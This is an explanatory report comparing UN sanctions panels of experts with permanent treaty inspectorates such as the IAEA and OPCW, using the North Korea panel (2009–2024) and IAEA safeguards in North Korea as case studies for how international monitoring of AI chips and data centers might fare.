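# Sanctions panels and permanent inspectorates as models for monitoring AI chips and data centers

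## Two kinds of monitoring body and four tests for comparing them

International monitors check whether a government keeps to an agreement or to rules that other states have imposed on it. For nuclear, chemical and other weapons of mass destruction (WMD), two kinds of body have done most of this work. A panel of experts is a small group of contracted specialists who investigate breaches of United Nations (UN) sanctions and report to a committee of the Security Council, the UN's fifteen-member body for peace and security. The panel's mandate lapses unless the Council renews it. A standing inspectorate is a permanent organization, usually founded on a treaty, with its own staff, laboratories and legal rights to inspect. The two best known are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition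 of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

Researchers have proposed international agreements to limit the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and these agreements would need monitoring too. Under most of the proposals, the monitor would watch specialized computer chips and the buildings that house them. No international inspectorate for AI exists, so the record of the weapons monitors is the closest available evidence of how one might fare.

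### AI chips and data centers

An AI chip is a specialized processor that carries out huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Many AI chips descend from graphics processors, and the American company Nvidia designs the most widely used ones. Developers need them in bulk for training, which adjusts billions of numerical settings in a model until its output improves, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. A data center is a building or group of buildings that supplies computers with electricity, cooling and network connections. The largest AI data centers hold hundreds of thousands of chips and draw as much power as a city.

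Proposed agreements focus on this hardware because datasets, training methods and finished models are easy to copy and can cross a border in a file. Chips are physical objects, and very few companies can make advanced ones. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces most of them, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Nuclear inspectors similarly track uranium and plutonium rather than scientific knowledge. The comparison is limited because AI chips are ordinary commercial goods with mostly civilian uses. Better training methods also let a developer reach the same result with fewer chips, so states would have to revise any limit expressed in chips.

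A monitor would have to find out how many chips exist, where they are, and what their owners use them for. Factory and sales records can provide a partial count. Locating the chips is harder, because owners resell and move them, smugglers hide them, and a server full of them fits in a van. Determining their use is harder still, because a chip looks the same whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions, and the company that runs it has trade secrets to protect on the same machines.

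### Panels of experts

Article 29 of the United Nations Charter lets the Security Council create whatever subsidiary organs it thinks it needs. These include sanctions committees, on which all fifteen Council members sit, and the expert bodies that assist them. In *A Primer on Subsidiary Bodies of Sanctions Committees*, Kapoor (2024) counted nine expert bodies supporting ten of the fourteen committees active in June 2024. Expert bodies multiplied in the 1990s because committees in New York struggled to tell whether anyone was obeying the sanctions. The Angola panel's March 2000 report, which publicly named companies and sitting heads of state, became the model for later panels.

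A sanctions panel usually has fewer than twelve members, according to *Tools for Compliance and Enforcement from Beyond WMD Regimes* (Revill, Katz and colleagues, 2021). The UN hires members as consultants, generally for a year at a time, and funds most panels from its regular budget. The short contracts are meant to keep the experts independent of the institution, but they don't include paid leave or medical insurance. Critics argue that these terms deter good candidates, which the UN Secretariat has denied at least once.

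A panel has few legal powers. Its members write to governments and companies, travel, interview suspected violators and search public databases, but they cannot compel anyone to hand over documents or let them into a site. According to Kapoor, the panel on North Korea reported in 2016 that UN member states had still not answered about 40 percent of its requests. A panel also makes no decisions itself. It reports to its committee, or through the committee to the Council, and only those two bodies can add a name to a sanctions list.

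A sanctions panel's findings can still lead governments to penalize a country. In 2012, one such body accused Rwanda of violating an arms embargo, and the United States, the United Kingdom, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Union suspended aid.

### Renewal and the veto

The Council usually decides once a year whether to renew a panel. Renewal counts as a decision of substance, which under Article 27 of the Charter requires nine of the fifteen votes and the agreement of the five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A vote against by any of the five is a veto and defeats the resolution, however many others support it. A permanent member that dislikes a text can instead abstain and let it pass, as the United Nations' *Voting System* page explains.

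The veto is so effective against panels because their mandates expire. If a panel ran until the Council voted to close it, a hostile permanent member would need nine votes and no veto from the other four. Because the mandate has to be renewed, that member can end the panel alone by vetoing the renewal. Russia did this to the North Korea panel in March 2024, with thirteen members voting for renewal and China abstaining. Lederer (2024) reported that the sanctions the panel had monitored remained in place.

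A panel can also come close to lapsing even when no member casts a veto. In May 2026, the Security Council extended South Sudan's sanctions and panel with nine votes in favor, the minimum needed to pass, none against and six abstentions (United Nations, *Security Council Renews Sanctions on South Sudan for One Year*, 2026).

Council members can also stop a panel by blocking appointments to it. The Secretariat draws up a list of experts and circulates it to the committee, where any Council member may object to a name without giving a reason. One of Kapoor's interviewees said that the objections usually come from the permanent five. A political dispute can also keep a panel from being formed at all, as has happened with Iran. Britain, France and Germany hold that in 2025 they validly triggered the "snapback", a clause that restores the UN sanctions lifted under the 2015 nuclear agreement with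 Iran. China, Russia and Iran maintain that the Council's role in the matter has expired, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The two sides therefore disagree about whether the sanctions committee and its panel exist. The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the committee had no chair and nobody had reconstituted the panel. Liberia, an elected Council member, had proposed that the UN Secretariat run a temporary reporting mechanism to fill the gap, according to the United Nations' *10168th Meeting (PM)* summary.

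### Standing inspectorates

A treaty organization, by contrast, continues unless its members act to stop it. *The Role of International Organizations in WMD Compliance and Enforcement* (Findlay 2020) describes the model that the IAEA and the OPCW share. All member states meet in a general conference. A smaller executive body, also made up of states, makes the politically difficult decisions. A secretariat of international civil servants does the technical work, including inspections.

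No state has a veto in these governing bodies. Under the IAEA's Statute, its Board of Governors decides most questions by a simple majority of those present and voting, and the budget by two-thirds. Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that created the OPCW, requires decisions on matters of substance to have the support of two-thirds of all 41 Executive Council members, or 28 votes. A government can therefore block such a decision only if at least fourteen members don't support it.

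Both texts bar staff from taking instructions from any government, and governments from trying to influence staff. Both organizations charge their members dues on a scale modeled on the UN's, so the richest states pay most. A member that falls two years behind normally loses its vote, but before then a large contributor can constrain the organization's work by paying late, without having to win a vote.

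Inspectors have broader powers than a panel. A state first declares the items, sites and activities that the agreement covers, and inspectors then check the declaration. Where states have asked the IAEA to apply safeguards (its system of declarations, measurements, seals, cameras and inspections), the IAEA's Statute entitles inspectors to "access at all times to all places and data" that the task requires, within the limits of the particular agreement. Officials of the host state may accompany the inspectors but may not delay them.

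If inspectors find a breach, they report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board must inform all member states, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. Only the Security Council can impose binding sanctions on a state, and Findlay observes that all the WMD treaties leave enforcement to it. A permanent member therefore cannot single-handedly suppress a finding by the IAEA's Board, but it can veto binding sanctions in response.

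Another limit of a permanent inspectorate is that member states can leave it. The IAEA's Statute allows them to withdraw by written notice, as North Korea has done.

### Four tests

The first test, access, is whether inspectors actually get into the places they are investigating. A right to enter helps them get in but does not count as access by itself.

Continuity is whether the monitoring runs without gaps. A body needs a mandate that does not lapse and what inspectors call continuity of knowledge, which is an unbroken record of where the monitored items are, kept through seals, cameras and visits. If nobody has watched a store of uranium or a hall of AI chips for six months, a returning inspector has to count everything again and may still not learn what left in the meantime.

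Institutional memory is a body's ability to keep its files, methods and experienced people. An inspectorate that a government has shut out loses continuity in that country, but it still has its archives and analysts when the government lets it back in. Panels do badly on this test. Kapoor found that they have no central information system and that material passes unsystematically from one year's panel to the next, a weakness that a review had already identified in 2003. Some committees, however, keep a database that they share with their experts. A permanent secretariat can also change its practice after a failure. As Findlay notes, the IAEA learned from Iraq that it could no longer ignore open-source signs of a possible breach.

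All international bodies face pressure from great powers, but to different degrees. A specialist whom Kapoor consulted said that governments, especially the Security Council's five permanent members, commonly press panels to soften or sharpen findings. Permanent members have also delayed reports that accused them or their partners. In 2023 Russia proposed dissolving the panel on Mali, where it reportedly had military activities. When the Council refused, Russia vetoed the renewal of the whole sanctions regime. In the standing bodies, great powers exert pressure by bargaining over votes. India had usually been lenient toward Iran on the IAEA's Board, but in 2005 it began voting for resolutions against Iran. Indian analysts linked the change to the nuclear agreement that India was then seeking with the United States. Findlay judges that great powers sometimes bully such organizations but rarely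 try to close them.

This last test matters more for AI than for most of the weapons cases because the United States and China have vetoes, unlike North Korea, Iraq, Iran and Syria. The two countries are home to the leading AI developers and to most of the world's AI computing power, so both would have a stake in the monitoring of AI chips from the first day. Revill and colleagues expect panels to run into political trouble whenever a permanent member has a stake in the matter under investigation.

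### Access and permanence are separate

It is tempting to assume that temporary bodies stay outside and permanent ones get in. Each of the four possible combinations has occurred.

| | Inspectors entered the sites | Inspectors did not enter, or lost entry |
|---|---|---|
| **Temporary body** | UN weapons inspectors in Iraq | UN panel on North Korea |
| **Permanent body** | OPCW inspectors at Syria's declared chemical weapons sites | IAEA at major nuclear sites in Iran |

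The inspectors in Iraq belonged to subsidiary bodies of the Security Council, as panels do, but the Council had given them sweeping rights of entry after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The permanent row shows that an organization with decades of experience and a treaty behind it can still be denied access to sites. The OPCW falls in both cells of that row. Its inspectors visited the sites that Syria had declared, but Syria's government refused to admit the OPCW team responsible for attribution (establishing who had carried out chemical attacks).

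Inspectors' access often depends on what the host government gains by allowing it. When the Council partly suspended its arms embargo on Somalia, it set up a Joint Verification Team of independent experts and Somali security officials to inspect government weapons stores. Revill and colleagues report that the team made more than thirty site visits between 2015 and mid-2019, although it had trouble getting into some armories. Somalia's government had good reason to cooperate because it wanted to import weapons.

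A legal right to enter is useful even when a government ignores it. Inspectors cannot force their way in, but if a state refuses them access to a site its agreement covers, the inspectorate can report a breach of that agreement. A panel without such a right can report only that a government declined to cooperate.

Some monitoring does not require entering a site. The organization for the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty is still provisional and cannot yet demand on-site inspections, because the treaty has not entered into force. But its sensors cover the globe, and underground explosions shake the earth far from the test site. It has publicly criticized tests by India, Pakistan and North Korea, none of which has signed the treaty. A large data center can also be detected from outside by its size, heat and power supply, but none of these reveals what the chips are computing.

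## The UN panel on North Korea, 2009 to 2024

After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, the Security Council adopted resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions and created a committee of Council members, the 1718 Committee, to oversee them. The committee had no investigators until after North Korea tested again in May 2009. On 12 June the Council, including China and Russia, unanimously adopted resolution 1874, which asked the Secretary-General to set up a panel of up to seven experts for an initial year.

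The resolution, whose text appears in the United Nations' *Security Council, Acting Unanimously, Condemns in Strongest Terms* (2009), ordered North Korea to give the IAEA access to any people, documents, equipment and facilities the agency thought necessary, but North Korea did not obey. By contrast, the resolution gave the panel no right to enter any country and only urged governments to cooperate with it.

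### Staff, money and reports

In 2013 the Council raised the number of experts to eight. They worked from New York and specialized in fields such as missiles, nuclear technology, customs, finance and shipping. They were formally independent, but the panel always included a national of each permanent member, plus one from Japan and one from South Korea. *Plugging a New Gap in Monitoring Sanctions on North Korea* (Green, Gowan and Ungar, 2024), an analysis for the conflict research organization Crisis Group, calls this composition unusual and notes long-standing suspicions that some experts were not fully independent of their governments.

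The United Nations proposed to spend $3,407,900 on the panel in 2024. Half was for the experts' fees, and $960,100 was for six support staff. The proposal included $144,200 for the eight experts' travel, or about $18,000 each. The panel carried out ten investigative missions in 2022 and planned twenty for 2024.

The panel normally wrote two reports a year, a midterm report in late summer and a final report early the following year. Over fifteen years it delivered twenty reports, the last 615 pages long. The reports covered North Korea's weapons programs and how it evaded sanctions, including through oil smuggling, hidden bank accounts and cybercrime. The Korea Times (2024) reported that the panel was investigating 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks from 2017 to 2023, worth about $3 billion.

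Annual mandates left little time to fill a vacant seat. The eighth member of the 2018–19 panel began work on 28 January 2019, less than three months before the mandate expired, according to the panel's *Report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1874 (2009)* (2019). On another occasion, former members told NK News, a news site that covers North Korea, that one vacancy could seriously weaken the panel's financial investigations.

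### A missile in Kharkiv

Most investigations began with public material or with intelligence from a government, which first removed anything that might expose its sources. The experts tried to corroborate this information by checking satellite images and databases and by writing to governments and companies. They gave the people and states they planned to name a chance to reply, and then all eight experts had to agree on the text.

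Most of this was desk work, but the panel could also travel. The United Nations encouraged states to invite the experts to investigate suspected violations and to examine goods that customs officers or police had seized. On one such invitation, three panel members, including Shuji Sue and Jonathan Brewer, investigated a missile that had struck the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv on 2 January 2024. *A DPRK missile in Ukraine* (Sue, Brewer and Oliemans, 2026) describes the investigation in detail. (DPRK stands for Democratic People's Republic of Korea, North Korea's official name.)

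Ukrainian investigators were the first to suspect that the missile was not Russian. Its markings were unfamiliar, its wiring lacked the usual coating and the workmanship was crude. Within a week they had moved the debris to Kyiv, where Conflict Armament Research, a British organization that traces weapons found in war zones, documented it on 11 January. Ukraine then invited the panel. Three experts studied the published analyses, rehearsed the inspection with the panel's missile specialist and other experts, and spent 17 to 19 April in Kyiv.

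On the first day, at a Ministry of Defense site, they measured and photographed the engine, rudders and steering parts. They compared the debris with pictures that North Korean state media had broadcast of Kim Jong Un touring a missile factory in August 2023. The debris had eight connecting brackets and 20 hatch bolts at the front of the engine, and 45 bolts around the nozzle, in the same arrangement as on the missiles in the factory. The steering mounts were trapezoidal, whereas those on Russia's similar Iskander-M missile are rounded. The rear of the engine measured about 110 centimeters across, compared with 92 for the Iskander-M.

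The next day, at a Ministry of Justice facility, the experts examined the electronics. A barometer had a handwritten Korean character on it. Many components had foreign brand names, and at least two appeared to be counterfeit, including a capacitor labeled "Rnboycan", apparently to imitate the Japanese maker Rubycon. Several engine parts were marked with the number 112 0801. The panel had worked out in a 2016 report that North Korean factories stamp dates in the country's own calendar. Year 112 in that calendar is 2023, so the experts could read the number as 1 August 2023.

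The identification is persuasive because it rests on many independent details, though one measurement adds less than it seems to. Sue and colleagues estimated the width of the front of the engine from a photograph of a North Korean missile in flight, but they set the photograph's scale by assuming that the base was 110 centimeters wide, like that of the missile in Kyiv. The match therefore shows only that the two missiles have the same proportions.

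The experts concluded that the debris came from a North Korean Hwasong-11 series missile and that North Korea had violated the arms embargo. They could not independently establish who had fired the missile or from where. Ukrainian data on its trajectory pointed to Russian territory. The experts reasoned that if Russian forces had controlled the missile there, Russia had probably violated the embargo too.

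By the time of the visit, Russia had already vetoed the panel's renewal. The three experts sent their report to the committee on 25 April, five days before the mandate expired. Normally the whole panel would have agreed on an account of the inspection and included it in the midterm report, due in August or September. That never happened, so the three experts' conclusion did not become a finding of the panel. It became public only because someone leaked the experts' 32-page report, which Reuters' *Exclusive-UN experts say North Korea missile landed in Ukraine's Kharkiv* (2024) described.

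Russia's ambassador dismissed the report in the Council on 28 June as "made-to-order material" and pointed out that its three authors came from Britain, Japan and South Korea. With the panel gone, a private organization, Conflict Armament Research, presented the evidence at the same meeting. Its head, Jonah Leff, told the Council that the group had "irrefutably" established that the debris was North Korean, according to ABC News' *Research expert tells UN it has 'irrefutably' established missile debris in Ukraine*.

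Missile debris was easy for the panel to examine because it had left North Korea and the government holding it wanted the experts to see it. AI chips that customs officers seize from smugglers would offer similar access, but a data center inside an unwilling state would not.

### The coordinator's criticisms

Eric Penton-Voak coordinated the panel for two years, until April 2023. Soon after the veto he published an assessment, *Imagining a Future for the DPRK Panel of Experts Monitoring Regime*, on 38 North, a website that analyzes North Korean affairs. He defends the value of the panel's work but argues that the UN had crippled the panel well before Russia closed it.

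His main complaint is that the panel's consensus rule let the Chinese and Russian members keep out whole investigations and remove or weaken analysis that their governments disliked. He says the UN Secretariat, which paid the experts and required them to be impartial, did nothing about it. Disagreement among the members also left an advance copy of one report with no analysis of how sanctions affected ordinary North Koreans, according to NK News' *UN report betrays infighting over humanitarian impact of North Korea sanctions*.

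The consensus rule seems to have delayed and weakened findings about the great powers without suppressing them completely. In 2021 the Chinese expert let a report go forward and recorded disagreement in footnotes, which Green and colleagues describe as highly unusual. The panel's last reports also discussed Russia's arms trade with North Korea, even though a Russian expert sat on the panel.

It also damaged the panel's supply of intelligence. Many of its cases began with sensitive material from governments. When Chinese and Russian experts objected to the best of this material and kept it from being published, the governments that had supplied it had less reason to share more. Penton-Voak reports that they became steadily less willing to do so.

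Even a published finding led to little action at the UN. Penton-Voak writes that the committee had acted on none of the panel's recommendations about implementing the sanctions since 2017, although it handled requests for humanitarian exemptions efficiently. The committee works by consensus. According to Security Council Report's *Fact Sheet on the 1718 Democratic People's Republic of Korea Sanctions Committee*, any member can put a proposed decision on hold, normally for up to six months and in extraordinary circumstances for three more. Penton-Voak blames the deadlock mostly on Russia and China, which in his view have had no interest in enforcing the sanctions since at least 2019. PISM's *Sanctions Regime on North Korea Weakens Further*, an analysis from a Polish research institute, is less one-sided, attributing the inaction first to the opening of US talks with North Korea and then to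 rising tension between the United States and China.

Penton-Voak also says the panel's computer systems were too obsolete for even basic analysis. He would have preferred trained investigators to the diplomats and former officials who filled many of the seats.

The panel's reports named firms, ships, individuals and bank accounts. Penton-Voak says that banks, insurers and corporate compliance departments acted on these details while the UN did not, though he gives no figures and notes that most of this happened out of sight. PISM likewise reports that banks and insurers used the information, for example to freeze assets. The reports also helped governments without intelligence services focused on Korea understand their obligations and improve their customs controls. A panel with no enforcement powers could therefore make evasion more expensive, as long as outsiders trusted its reports.

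### Monitoring from outside the UN

Penton-Voak proposes moving the monitoring out of the UN, so that governments opposed to the sanctions no longer control it. A multinational team would do the work, with members chosen for investigative skill rather than nationality and standing aside from cases involving their own countries. The team would have modern software and satellite imagery, and governments would have to trust it enough to share intelligence. It would report several times a year and publish shorter notices as incidents happened. People named in its reports would still have a chance to reply.

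Penton-Voak concedes that such a body would lose the UN's authority and perhaps its reputation for impartiality. Nobody would have to help it either, but that matters less, since resolution 1874 only urged governments to cooperate, and he recalls no useful reply from any accused state or company during his time on the panel. The loss of legal protection is more serious. UN status had largely deterred sanctions evaders from taking legal action, and an outside body that regularly named companies would need expensive legal help. He suggests housing it within another international organization.

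Green and colleagues also warn that governments and companies might be slower to act on reports without official standing. This matters because the panel's practical effect came mostly from the private sector's trust in it. Penton-Voak also accepts that moving the monitors would not make anyone more willing to enforce the sanctions.

### Whether other panels had the same faults

Penton-Voak, the panel's British coordinator, was personally involved in the dispute. In spring 2023 China insisted that he be replaced before the panel could continue, according to George Lopez, an American former panel member, in USIP's *With Russia's U.N. Veto, Where Do North Korea Sanctions Go From Here?*. NK News reported that a last-minute compromise forced him out. An earlier study of other panels suggests which of Penton-Voak's complaints apply more widely.

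*Monitoring UN Arms Embargoes* (LeBrun and Rigual 2016), a study for the Small Arms Survey, a research institute in Geneva, is based on interviews with 17 current and former panel members and 11 outside specialists and UN staff. It concentrated on the arms embargoes on Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Libya, Somalia and Sudan. It excluded panels concerned with nuclear proliferation, including the one on North Korea. The interviewers asked more than thirty questions about recruitment, investigation, information sharing, report writing and results.

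They then asked the experts to pick the most pressing of five problems. Recruiting and training qualified people came first. Obstacles to investigation, such as governments closing off areas or ignoring requests, was a close second. The other three choices were poor cooperation within the panel, interference in report writing and a lack of action on findings.

The experts also scored eight aspects of their work from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Freedom of movement and governments' responsiveness to findings had the lowest averages, though neither was below 2, and control over the text in their own field had the highest.

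| Penton-Voak's complaint about the North Korea panel | What members of other panels told LeBrun and Rigual |
|---|---|
| Nobody at the UN acted on findings | Governments' response to findings was among their lowest-scored experiences |
| Individual experts blocked findings | Control over their own text was their highest-scored experience, though some reported serious interference |
| Computer systems were obsolete | They called the old document system "archaic"; its replacement still could not analyze patterns in arms flows |

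Inaction and poor technology therefore appear to be general problems. Blocking by fellow experts looks more specific to the North Korea panel, probably because it worked by consensus and included nationals of all five permanent members. On other panels, pressure came more often from outside the panel. Interviewees said governments had asked them to remove findings. One reported an explicit threat of dismissal, and two said they were not reappointed because of their investigations.

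The study also found problems that Penton-Voak does not stress. Slow hiring cut some one-year mandates to seven or eight months of investigation. Almost all the experts wanted outgoing members to meet their replacements in person, which often did not happen. Many also relied on UN peacekeepers, who could collect data on weapons across a whole country, but the North Korea panel had no peacekeeping mission to draw on.

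Seventeen people are a small sample, and some answered separately for more than one panel or mandate. They spoke anonymously, so outsiders cannot check most of their accounts. But some of the dangers are documented. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Written Statement* (2019), Hugh Griffiths, who coordinated the North Korea panel in the late 2010s, recalled Michael Sharp and Zaida Catalán, two experts on the Democratic Republic of the Congo who were murdered while working there in March 2017.

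### The March 2024 veto

Russia and China voted to renew the panel in March 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and again in March 2023. Over the following year, Russia bought North Korean shells and missiles for the war, and the panel began to report on the trade. Lopez says Russia's anger at the panel began in early 2023, when a panel report included a photograph of rail traffic between Russia and North Korea and linked the traffic to the Wagner Group, a Russian paramilitary force.

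When talks on the next renewal began, Russia proposed that the sanctions themselves expire each year unless the Council renewed them. This would have let Russia end the sanctions with a single veto, as it could already end the panel, and the United States refused. The other members offered smaller concessions in a draft that made the midterm report confidential, which would have reduced publicity about Chinese violators, and linked the renewal to wider discussions about sanctions and dialogue. The Council postponed the vote from 22 to 28 March, but the delay produced no new text, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024).

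The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* records the Russian ambassador's reasons for the veto. He argued that the sanctions had neither achieved their aims nor encouraged dialogue, that they burdened ordinary North Koreans, and that they had no end date or procedure for easing them. He accused the panel of serving the West by using biased information, newspaper headlines and poor photographs. After the vote, he added that Western states wanted to use the panel to spread unfounded accusations against Russia.

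China abstained. Its representative said that sanctions should serve a political settlement and not last indefinitely. He or she also asked members to consider an earlier Chinese and Russian proposal to relax some of them on humanitarian grounds. The United States and its allies had hoped that China would restrain Russia. Chinese diplomats said they lacked the leverage, according to Green and colleagues.

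The American representative replied that Russia was silencing the panel because it had begun to report Russian violations. South Korea's representative compared the veto to destroying a security camera to avoid being caught. Malta's representative argued that disputes over the sanctions should be kept separate from renewing the mandate of the experts who monitor them.

Some of Russia's criticism of the panel was fair. Penton-Voak admits that the panel relied on Western information, though he says it checked what it received and repeatedly asked Russia and China for information of their own, which neither supplied. Russia's stated reasons explain the timing less well, because the sanctions were already open-ended and harsh in 2022 and 2023, when Russia voted for renewal. The difference was that Russia had since become a suspect. It had used its veto in a similar way in 2017 to end an investigation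 of chemical attacks in Syria.

### After the panel

Negotiations continued through April without success, and the panel closed on 30 April 2024. The next day the United States read a statement criticizing Russia on behalf of fifty countries and the European Union, according to Security Council Report's *August 2024 Monthly Forecast* (2024).

The panel's published reports remain and are its most lasting record. The UN's 2024 budget also lists an archive of the documents the panel had collected, but no new panel was coming in to take it over. The experts dispersed when their contracts ended. Sue and Brewer continued the Kharkiv case as private researchers and published their full account in an academic journal two years later.

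The committee still exists and can collect evidence, but Russia or China can stop its chair from even inviting a speaker. Some Western states suggested that the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, create a replacement for the panel. Japan and South Korea doubted that enough governments would support it. In October 2024 Japan, South Korea and the United States instead announced the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of like-minded states that works outside the UN and had issued two reports by March 2026.

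## The IAEA in North Korea: from inspection to satellite images

IAEA inspectors began checking North Korea's whole nuclear program in 1992, seventeen years before the Security Council created the sanctions panel. Within months, laboratory analysis contradicted the government's account of its plutonium. The agency has had no inspectors in the country since 2009, but it still reports on the program, mostly from satellite images.

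### How routine safeguards work

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires every member state without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. These agreements follow a model text from the early 1970s (INFCIRC/153) and are called comprehensive because they cover all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. The IAEA's older rules, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), applied only to particular materials and facilities, such as a reactor that another country had supplied.

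The system resembles stocktaking in a warehouse. The state first declares all its nuclear material in an initial report, which inspectors check through "ad hoc" inspections. Plant operators then divide their sites into zones, record everything that enters or leaves each zone, and report the changes through their government. Usually once a year, they also measure everything in the zone. Inspectors compare the records with the reports, count and weigh items, take radiation readings and send small samples to a laboratory. They then check whether the books balance:

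Material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships out 30, it should have 90 left. If inspectors find only 89.5, half a kilogram is unaccounted for. Small gaps are normal because measurements are imprecise and material sticks inside pipes, but the operator has to explain a larger one. The IAEA's benchmark is the "significant quantity", roughly enough to make a bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium.

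Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. A seal shows whether somebody has opened a container, though it doesn't stop them from doing so. If the seal is intact and the camera has recorded nothing suspicious, inspectors can rely on their last measurement without repeating it.

The equation can't reveal material that a state never entered in its books. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) notes that Iraq had run a large secret weapons program, part of it close to research sites that the IAEA was inspecting. Inspectors therefore have to check whether a declaration is complete as well as correct.

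This work requires a large organization. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* puts the IAEA's regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million. Safeguards usually take more than a third of the regular budget, and the safeguards department has roughly 900 staff. The North Korea panel, which covered a single country, had only eight experts and a small support staff.

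### The plutonium that did not match

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until 10 April 1992. On 4 May it submitted its initial report. Later that month Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, visited the nuclear complex at Yongbyon, about 100 kilometers north of Pyongyang. His hosts showed him an unfinished plant they called the Radiochemical Laboratory. It was built for reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel.

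North Korean officials said the plant had separated about 100 grams of plutonium in a single operation in spring 1990, using a few damaged fuel rods from a small reactor nearby. That was far too little for a bomb. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste and wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where technicians handle purified plutonium. The IAEA's laboratory in Austria and partner laboratories in Europe and the United States analyzed the samples.

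The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) describes the resulting inconsistencies only in general terms. Albright's *North Korean Plutonium Production* (1994) explains the analysis in more detail, based partly on what officials told him.

One test dated the plutonium. It contains several isotopes, which are forms of the element with different masses. Plutonium-241 decays into another element, americium-241, with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate. If none was left at the start, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 after t years is:

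2^(t/14.3) − 1

The ratio is about 5 percent after one year, 10 percent after two and 16 percent after three. The wipes pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. If North Korea had separated all its plutonium in spring 1990, they would all have pointed to that date.

Contamination with leftover americium or traces of older plutonium would make a sample look older than it was, but it would not make plutonium from 1990 look as though it came from 1991. The most recent date was therefore especially hard to reconcile with North Korea's account.

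Another test compared the plutonium with the waste. The longer and more intensely a reactor irradiates fuel, the more of the fuel's plutonium-239 absorbs neutrons and becomes plutonium-240. Plutonium and waste from the same rods should therefore have matching shares of plutonium-240, but the waste and glove-box samples did not match the plutonium North Korea had presented. This implied that the plant had processed other rods too. The IAEA also calculated that the fuel had been irradiated more than North Korea had declared, so it had probably yielded more plutonium.

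North Korea replied that waste from a small experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had misjudged how irradiation varied within the reactor. Some American and IAEA officials thought these explanations might account for a few of the discrepancies, but according to Albright, the explanations could not account for the glove-box measurements.

The samples showed that the declaration was wrong, but not by how much. The extra plutonium amounted to a few tens of grams at most if it had come from a Soviet-supplied research reactor, but it could have been several kilograms if it had come from the small reactor's fuel. Albright put the possible total at 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two weapons.

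### The special inspection and the Security Council

To narrow that range, the IAEA needed to see the waste. It suspected that North Korea had hidden two waste sites at Yongbyon. American satellite photographs taken over several years showed an outdoor waste store that workers had since covered with earth and landscaped. They also showed a two-story building about 150 meters from the Radiochemical Laboratory. Workers had piled earth around its lower story, turning it into a basement, and trenches suggested that pipes connected the building to the laboratory.

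IAEA officials had briefly visited this building on 14 September 1992, when North Korea was still inviting them to see any site they liked. They saw one story, under military control, with no sign of a basement, and they had no equipment for finding one. When the agency asked to return and take samples from below ground, North Korea refused. It said both suspected sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear program, and it objected to the IAEA's use of information from a third party.

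The IAEA replied that it had no interest in unrelated military matters, but that military use alone could not exempt a site from inspection. It added that its own samples had cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore what other governments had told it about the sites. The sanctions panel often had no such evidence of its own to cite when Russia accused it of relying on Western information.

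On 9 February 1993 Blix requested a special inspection of both sites. Article 73 of North Korea's agreement allowed this if the information a state had provided was "not adequate for the Agency to fulfil its responsibilities". But Article 77 required the agency to consult the government and get its agreement to any additional access. If the two sides disagreed, the Board of Governors could declare the access "essential and urgent" and call on the state to grant it without delay. The Board did so on 25 February, giving North Korea a month to comply.

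*UN Security Council's Waning Role in Addressing Nuclear Nonproliferation* (Mutalov, 2025) points out that the Board deliberately avoided the word "non-compliance", which would have obliged it to report North Korea to the Security Council. North Korea nevertheless announced on 12 March that it was leaving the NPT, citing American and South Korean military exercises and the IAEA's alleged bias. Withdrawal takes three months, so the agency told North Korea that its safeguards agreement was still in force.

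On 1 April the Board found that North Korea was in non-compliance and that the IAEA could not verify that the country had diverted no material to weapons. The Board referred the matter to the Security Council. China voted against the referral but has no veto on the Board.

The Council responded on 11 May with resolution 825, on which China abstained. The resolution imposed no sanctions. It "called upon" North Korea to comply, wording that Mutalov argues made it non-binding. In June, North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT one day before it would have taken effect. The special inspection procedure had led to a formal finding of a breach, but North Korea never admitted inspectors to the two sites.

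### What a panel could have learned without samples

A sanctions panel in 1992 would have had some information to work with. American intelligence had discovered the small reactor in the 1980s, and by 1989 the press was reporting a suspected plutonium separation plant. A panel could have used the reactor's size and operating history to estimate how much plutonium it might have produced. It could also have published the photographs of the two waste sites, if a government had shared them.

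But a panel could not have told whether North Korea had separated 100 grams of plutonium once or several kilograms over three years, because both would have looked much the same in satellite images. North Korea would also have had no duty to give the panel a declaration, so there might have been no official figure to check.

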